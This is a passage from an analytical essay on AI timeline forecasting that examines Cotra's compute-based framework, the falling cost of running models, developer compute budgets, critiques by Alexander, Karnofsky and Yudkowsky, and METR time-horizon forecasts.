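Ord concludes that practical uses of AI agents will lag further and further behind what METR's tests show to be possible. Epoch AI agrees that new abilities can be expensive at first, but argues that they soon get cheaper. Developers can train smaller models on a large model's reasoning, teach models to reason more concisely, and use each new generation of hardware. Epoch AI estimates that overall costs fall "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a job that an AI could first do for $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

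These claims are compatible, because Epoch AI is describing what happens to an ability after it appears and Ord is describing the cost when it first appears. If a system costs c times as much as a person and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, the wait until it matches human cost is

years = log c / log f

For a system that starts out 100 times as expensive as a person, the wait depends heavily on which measure of falling costs applies.

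| Measure | Fall per year | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Token price at equal capability (Zhu) | 1.7x | 9 years |
| Cost of a fixed score, better algorithms only (Gundlach and colleagues) | 3x | 4.2 years |
| Cost of a fixed score (Gundlach and colleagues) | 5x to 10x | 2 to 2.9 years |
| Cost of a completed task (Emberson and Roodman) | 13x | 1.8 years |

The rates in the last two rows suit this question best because they include the savings from distillation. Those savings count here because the expensive system already exists and other systems can be trained on its outputs.

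Ord's lag grows only if c, the starting cost of a new ability relative to human labor, rises from one new ability to the next. If c triples with each year's new abilities, and the cost of each ability then falls tenfold a year, the lag grows by about six months every year. It would stay constant if starting costs rose only as fast as human wages.

Costs may not keep falling this fast. Epoch AI thinks that very small models probably can't have strong general abilities however developers train them, and that models trained mostly to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle. Such models also do especially well on benchmarks, so the cost of real work may be falling more slowly than measured costs. Zhu's index was flat in early 2026, which could be another sign of a slowdown, though Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5.5, released that September, costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5.

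Even a wait of two to four years is short compared with the more than twenty years that changing the assumed horizon length can add to Cotra's forecast. But it could matter a great deal to someone who expects transformative AI around 2030, because the first system might exist for several years before it made economic sense to use it widely.

### How many copies a current model could run as

The same test can be done in FLOP, using round numbers for a large current model. The training total and model size are assumptions, because developers rarely publish either.

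- Training used 5e26 FLOP.
- The model uses 2e11 parameters per token, at 2 FLOP per parameter.
- One copy working at human speed processes 4 tokens a second.

A copy then needs 2 × 2e11 × 4 = 1.6e12 FLOP per second, and the compute used for training would run it for

5e26 / 1.6e12 ≈ 3.1e14 seconds

which is about 10 million copy-years. This is about a third of the 32 million that Cotra's figures imply for the short-horizon network, although both the training run and the model are far smaller than hers. Training still takes vastly more compute than running one copy.

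If every task needs 100 parallel attempts, though, 10 million copy-years produce only 100,000 worker-years, enough to staff one very large company for a year. If each task needs one attempt and m is 46, roughly the figure for o3 on tasks near its limit, they produce about 220,000 worker-years.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats a prediction from an earlier essay that the resources used to train a powerful AI could run "millions of instances of it" at 10 to 100 times human speed. He links the number to the computing clusters expected around 2027. If the assumed training run took 100 days, its chips could run about 36 million copies at human speed, 3.6 million at 10 times human speed, or 360,000 at 100 times. His claim is plausible if FLOP is the only constraint, at least at the lower speed. If each task took 100 attempts, the 3.6 million copies could do only as much work as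 36,000 copies that each needed one attempt.

Some of the other low estimates are based on the brain's computing power. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* calculates that OpenAI could run about 100,000 digital workers if each needed the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s, around 500 times fewer than Epoch AI's own method gives. At the 1e16 FLOP/s that Cotra assumes for a transformative model, the number would be 10,000. Current models run on far less, but they can't do everything a person can, and a model that could might need to be much larger.

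In the framework, running one copy at human speed for an hour takes 5.8e15 FLOP, which costs about 6 cents at Cotra's 2020 price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar. Ord's figures for having a model do an hour of human work are between 7 and 6,000 times higher. This is partly because the models he compares differ in size from the assumed one and their prices include profit. Much of the rest of the gap presumably comes from m, since an agent may generate and read far more text than a person would for the same job.

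### Memory and long contexts

The copy count also leaves out the memory limits that make generating text slower than training on it. These limits get tighter as the text gets longer, because the chip has to read the copy's whole record of its text so far to generate each new token.

Suppose an agent is working with 100,000 tokens of text and the record takes 50 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure that varies widely between designs. The chip then reads 5 gigabytes to produce one token. At 500 operations for each byte it can read, the chip could do 2.5e12 operations in that time, but the token requires only 4e11. Memory speed would therefore limit the chip to about a sixth of the copies estimated from the FLOP count, or about a sixtieth with a million tokens of text. Developers can reduce the loss by compressing the record or having the model read only parts of it.

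An agent's total token count is a poor guide to its cost because some kinds of token are priced much higher than others. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* found that 90% to 94% of an agent's tokens were stored text that it reread, but these accounted for only 27% to 38% of the cost at the list prices of Kimi K3, an open model. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the cost, because an output token cost about 50 times as much as a reread one.

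The number of possible copies can also be estimated from memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. This estimate covers all the chips shipped, while the FLOP calculation gave 36 million copies on the chips used for one training run. The counts aren't directly comparable, because an agent may work much faster than a person, but together they suggest that FLOP alone can greatly overstate how many copies a developer could run.

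In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects agents with long contexts to put particular strain on computing capacity if current trends continue. The best models would then become more expensive to use, and most people would switch to smaller ones. Epoch AI thinks these smaller models would soon match today's best, so ordinary users might not lose any capability.

### Where developers use their compute

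Anthropic's filing gives the clearest picture of how one developer divides its compute, and most of that compute goes to uses other than serving customers. If serving customers had taken most of it, that might have seemed to show that the trained model was expensive to run.

| First half of the year | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
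| Free access, at most | $119 million | $640 million |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

The last two rows are estimates by Tom's Hardware. Serving paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the spending in 2026, compared with at most 44% a year earlier. The company did not report how it divides the rest between final training runs and experiments. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024.

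Developing models also requires inference. Reinforcement learning uses it to generate rollouts, and staff use trained models to write code and run experiments. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers is doubling roughly every month. A growing part of the research budget therefore pays for running models, and Cotra's calculation leaves this spending out.

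Epoch AI estimates that total compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. It estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion.

Total spending on inference depends on the number of tasks as well as the cost of each, so a large bill does not mean that each task is expensive. If the cost of a task falls to a fifth of what it was and people buy 20 times as many, spending rises fourfold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes an industry in which computing costs are falling quickly and usage is rising faster still. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

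Anthropic's accounts fit this explanation. Its serving costs rose 2.3-fold in a year, while its revenue rose 14-fold. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) adds that a typical group of existing customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Customers are unlikely to have increased their spending so much if the models' work was worth less than it cost them.

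Anthropic's serving costs might have risen further with more chips, since it told investors that demand exceeded its available compute. Its revenue growth may also be slowing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that quarterly revenue rose from $4.7 billion to $11.6 billion and then, according to media reports, to $16.8 billion. If customers bought fewer tasks, the inference bill could fall without the model becoming cheaper to run.

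Sales figures also cover only the work that customers thought worth buying. They will rarely include an agent that costs $350 an hour to do what an engineer does for $120, and the first transformative model would be most likely to be too expensive for that kind of work.

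## Repairing the framework or replacing it

Running costs are one of several reasons to doubt Cotra's original dates. Forecasters can keep using her work by correcting its inputs or treating its dates as limits. Some critics think the brain comparisons never had value, and others have replaced them with measurements of current models.

### Correcting the growth rates

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that the framework needs little more than better inputs. Cotra's estimates of spending and chip prices were close, and more compute did drive progress in the following years. Alexander thinks that if Cotra had changed only her rate of algorithmic progress to the correct one, her 2020 forecast would have given roughly the dates people expect now.

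His evidence is John Crox's recalculation, which gives a date of 2030. But Crox reran Davidson's 2023 model, not Cotra's original. Davidson's model is one of the successors that kept a training requirement, as is Epoch AI's GATE. Changing the growth rates alone moved Davidson's date only from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also cut the training requirement, assuming 2022 algorithms, from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP. He based the cut on a guess that 2024 AI systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he admits that such guesses are hard to ground in data.

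Cotra's overall median requirement is close to the medium-horizon network's median of 3e34 FLOP. She gives the lifetime anchor, the short-horizon network and the genome anchor a combined weight of 35%, and half of the medium-horizon network's 30% brings the total to 50%. Alexander finds that dropping every anchor except the medium-horizon network barely changes the forecast. With algorithmic progress of 3x a year, a 2025 training run of 5e26 FLOP is equivalent to 1.2e29 FLOP in 2020, which is 5.4 orders of magnitude below the 3e34 median. If effective compute grows 10.7x a year, developers will close the gap in a little over five years, around 2030.

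So Alexander's conclusion holds up better than his evidence for it, though the result still depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, the number he corrected. With Cotra's old rate of about 1.3x a year, the same calculation gives about 2043, because spending reaches her ceiling of 1% of GDP first and growth then slows. With Epoch AI's best guess of 10x, it gives about 2027. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, complained that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for rates like this one. If she had used a range, she would probably have put the chance of the compute being affordable by 2030 above 8%.

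A higher rate of algorithmic progress also reduces the weight on the low anchors, which offsets some of the change. Removing the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon network would move the median close to the top of the medium-horizon range. That might raise the compute requirement by two orders of magnitude and delay the forecast date by two years.

### What an order of magnitude is worth

If effective compute grows by a factor of G each year, multiplying the training requirement by x delays the date by

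years = log x / log G

Each order of magnitude shifts the forecast by 1.8 years at 3.6x annual growth, the rate Alexander says Cotra expected, and by about one year at 10.7x. The same conversion lets the adjustments for reinforcement learning and inference be compared, in years, with the choice of horizon length.

| Change | Orders of magnitude | Years at 3.6x | Years at 10.7x |
|---|---|---|---|
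| Counting reinforcement-learning compute twice, when it equals pretraining compute | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A tenfold efficiency gain from reasoning models | 1 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 100 times the inference per task, at Jones's exchange rate | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| The most that Villalobos and Atkinson thought combined inference methods could save | 3 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Medium horizon instead of short | 3.5 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
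| Long horizon instead of short | 7 | 12.6 | 6.8 |

The only break in the trends that Alexander saw since Cotra's forecast was that model capabilities grew faster after models began to think for longer in 2024. He judged this change probably too small to explain her error. The table supports his judgment, since a tenfold gain accounts for one or two years of an error of about 20 years.

A critic replying to Alexander on a discussion forum in 2026 argued that he dismissed the change too quickly. Each numbered GPT model up to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 probably used at most ten times as much as GPT-4. The critic credits longer thinking with much of the difference. The missing factor of ten corresponds to one to two years in the table. The critic and Alexander can both be right, because one to two years is a large part of the progress between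 two models released less than two and a half years apart but a small part of a 20-year error.

The adjustments matter more as the forecast date gets closer. Three years is a small change to a 2050 forecast made in 2020, but it is more than half the time between 2025 and 2030. The adjustments will also move the forecast by more years if growth in effective compute slows. If the largest run cost $1 billion in 2025 and spending grows 2.5x a year, spending reaches Cotra's ceiling around 2031. After that, effective compute grows only about 4x a year even if algorithms keep improving at 3x, and an adjustment of one order of magnitude moves the forecast by 1.7 years.

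The table leaves out the wait for running costs to fall. For a system that starts out 100 times as expensive as a person, the wait was about two to three years at the rates measured for fixed benchmark scores. That is longer than the one-year effect of a tenfold efficiency gain at the faster growth rate. A bigger training budget does not shorten the wait.

### Reading the dates as limits

Karnofsky avoids much of this trouble by using Cotra's framework for a more modest purpose, which is to decide which probabilities are defensible. He thinks it very unlikely that anyone will build transformative AI through one giant run of trial and error. He expects narrow systems to spread through the economy and attract money and data, until some combination of them can automate enough of science to be transformative. He notes that climate models are built to include every major influence on temperature,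 while Cotra's framework leaves out influences that are almost certain to matter.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two-thirds | One-third to 90% |

The case for transformative AI by 2060 is that developers will by then be able to afford nearly any training run the framework suggests they might need, and will have had 40 years to solve the other problems. Karnofsky would be "at least mildly surprised" if they failed. He would normally translate that into a probability of 60% to 65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such an unusual claim carries a burden of proof.

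Running costs hardly affect this argument for 2060. At Cotra's prices, an hour of thinking at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second would cost about half a cent by then. Even a model that needed 1,000 times as much thinking as a person could do an hour of human work for about $5.50. The option of using more inference also cannot push the limit later, because it gives developers who can't afford the full training run another way to get the same work done, and developers who can afford the run can ignore it.

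The costs do matter for 2036, when the same hour of thinking would cost about $4 and a model that needed 46 times as much thinking as a person would cost nearly $200 for an hour of human work. A forecaster who wants a limit on when AI transforms the economy, and not just on when someone can train it, therefore needs a second condition for the near dates, which is that the model must cost less to run than the people it replaces.

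Correcting the growth rates is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's ranges. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50%, but the corrected calculation puts the median around 2030. He also wrote that if long-horizon tasks turned out to be important, it was hard to imagine enough compute by 2036. With algorithms improving 3x a year, the long-horizon median of 1e38 FLOP becomes affordable around 2035, even after spending reaches its ceiling. That date is doubtful, though, because it requires algorithms to have improved about 20-million-fold since 2020, and Cotra allowed at most about 100,000-fold for any anchor over the whole century.

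Karnofsky acknowledged that compute was not the only obstacle, and warned that it might be prohibitively hard to give a model enough attempts at the tasks that matter most. Developers now spend heavily on reinforcement-learning environments to provide those attempts, and Cotra's method sets no limit on how long it will take to build good environments for year-long tasks.

### Whether brains are a guide at all

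Yudkowsky objects to the framework itself. He argues that the computation a brain performs, or that evolution performed, is the amount one particular process needed to produce intelligence. Engineers use a different process, and the amount they need depends on a design that nobody yet has. On this view, better growth rates would make the forecast more precise, but it would still estimate the wrong quantity.

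Alexander's critic makes a related point about rough estimates. If someone multiplies five guesses, each wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is still useful, though typically wrong by a factor of about five. But if one guess has no connection to the truth, the result has none either, and averaging several such estimates does not help. The critic's example is the evolution anchor, which mostly counts the nervous systems of tiny worms.

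The evolution anchor has little influence on the forecast date. Without it, the median stays within the medium-horizon range, and Alexander argues that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out anyway. The critic replies that two absurd estimates are a reason to distrust the person who made them, even if they happen to cancel. This is a fair warning, but it doesn't show that the medium-horizon estimate is wrong.

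A more specific criticism applies to all of the neural-network anchors. It comes from David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated that 2020 models were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one, partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. They therefore provide almost no evidence about the algorithms of 2020, the year from which the whole calculation of algorithmic progress starts.

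Cotra built a smaller allowance into the neural-network anchors, a factor of ten over the brain. By her formula, a tenfold error in the running rate still makes the training requirement wrong by a factor of 63, equivalent to between 1.7 and 3.2 years on the same basis as the table above.

Her rate of 1e16 FLOP per second may be too high, judging by current models. With the round numbers used earlier for a large model, a copy working at human speed needs about 1.6e12 FLOP per second, some 6,000 times less. Such models can already do software tasks that take a person hours. If 1e14 FLOP per second were enough for a transformative model, the medium-horizon median would fall from 3e34 to about 8e30 FLOP. Nobody knows whether 1e14 would be enough, because no transformative model exists to compare with.

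The method has a better record than the objection suggests. The AI Futures Project has given up the brain comparison but still considers its track record surprisingly good. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it to predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. But the record includes at least one clear miss, Hans Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI in 2010.

Yudkowsky was also right that 2050 was too late. He had reasoned that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, people would invent better ones first. Alexander gives him credit for this, but notes that existing methods worked sooner. Yudkowsky's argument implies only that the date should be earlier than Cotra's, so someone who rejects brain comparisons and still wants a date needs another way to estimate it.

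### Forecasting from measured tasks

The AI Futures Project gets its dates from what models can already do. Its model of December 2025 is built around METR's time horizon, which measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. METR times people on a set of software tasks, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

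Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b is how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. A horizon of five hours means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, though the agent itself may finish in minutes.

Cotra's effective horizon length helps determine how much compute a training run needs, whereas METR's horizon measures what the finished model can do. A model trained almost entirely to predict the next token, with an effective horizon of a fraction of a second, can complete a task that takes a person an hour. Alexander confuses the two when he argues that METR's results rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor because models can now do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. If anything, success on long tasks after mostly short-horizon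 training is evidence for that anchor.

The forecast still uses effective compute, but it estimates the amount required from METR's time-horizon trend instead of from the brain. The forecasters choose a time horizon at which an AI could replace a company's programmers. They then estimate how much effective compute that horizon requires and project when a developer will have it, allowing for slower growth in spending and for AI that speeds up its own development. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for this "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within three months, partly because of METR's revised measurements and the results of new models. An automated coder is a narrower achievement than transformative AI, so these dates can't directly replace Cotra's.

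This approach avoids most of the accounting problems from the earlier sections. If reinforcement learning or longer thinking lets a model finish harder tasks, its time horizon rises, and the forecaster doesn't have to decide which FLOP to count or how to convert between training and inference compute. But the forecaster can't tell where the improvement came from, which matters if one source is about to run out. Kokotajlo thinks the faster trend since 2024 probably reflects the early, rapid growth of reinforcement learning and will slow down. With his other settings unchanged and a steady exponential trend, the automated coder arrives in 2034, or in 2030 if the recent doubling time of about four months continues. That four-year difference is larger than most of the adjustments for reinforcement learning and inference in the repaired version of Cotra's framework.

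The cost of each task can also rise without affecting the trend. Suppose that an agent has a horizon of five hours and costs $10 for each hour of human work it replaces. If its horizon doubles every four months and that cost triples every year, then after three years it can do a 2,560-hour project for about $690,000. An engineer at $120 an hour would do it for about $307,000. METR's chart would look the same if the agent's hourly cost had stayed at $10.

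The AI Futures Project deals with this partly through its definitions. Its automated coder has to match the company's human programmers while using no more than 5% of the company's compute, so a system that needed far more compute to do the work would not count. This still leaves a difficulty, because the trend that the forecasters extrapolate has no such limit. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, also doubts that inference explains most of the trend. On METR's tasks, GPT-4o levelled off at a horizon of around ten minutes however many tokens it used, while GPT-5 passed two hours, a gap that no practical amount of extra thinking would have closed.

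METR is running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models reliably. Cotra, who now works at METR, describes the problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of four months, that interval covers about 15 months of progress. METR's set had only 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

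No one knows how long a horizon is enough, either. Kokotajlo asks whether an automated coder needs a horizon of one month or 100 years. In working hours, 100 years is about 1,200 times as long as a month, or ten doublings. Those take three and a half years at the recent pace and six years at the older pace of one doubling every seven months. This range is smaller than the gap between Cotra's short and long horizons, but it is the same kind of uncertainty, now about task length instead of compute.

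Cotra suspects that time horizon may stop being a useful measure beyond a few weeks. Debugging a program is hard to divide among several people, but a project that takes a person a year is usually a collection of smaller jobs. An AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore manage much larger projects by dividing them among copies and keeping careful records. She doubts this would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project well enough might take two months. If it works even fairly well, it weakens the case for her long-horizon anchor, because a model could do year-long projects without needing a year of experience for each piece of training feedback.

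### Cotra's later forecasts

Cotra's recent forecasts rely on METR's time horizon and other benchmarks, and she has not used them to correct her anchors. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in October 2025, she argued that AI might soon automate AI research and greatly accelerate progress. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She expected the longest time horizon to be 24 hours and gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research. She gave a 5% chance of a system that outperformed the best human expert in every field at a comparable cost.

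Within weeks, she considered the first of these forecasts much too low. After the results for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the time horizon on tasks like METR's would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She kept her 10% estimate for automated research in 2026 and thought it far more likely over the next three to five years. But she could no longer find a solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

In a footnote to the January forecasts, Cotra wrote that she thought the amount of inference compute a forecaster allowed usually didn't matter, because an AI either can't do a task on any realistic budget or can do it very cheaply compared with a person. Where the budget did matter, she would allow the AI as much as a person would cost. Ord's figures for o3 and GPT-5 show that agents can be expensive near the limit of their abilities, so her generalisation is weakest for tasks that AI has only just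 become able to do. Her rule for cases where the budget matters still limits what the trained model may cost to run, and her 2020 framework had no such limit.
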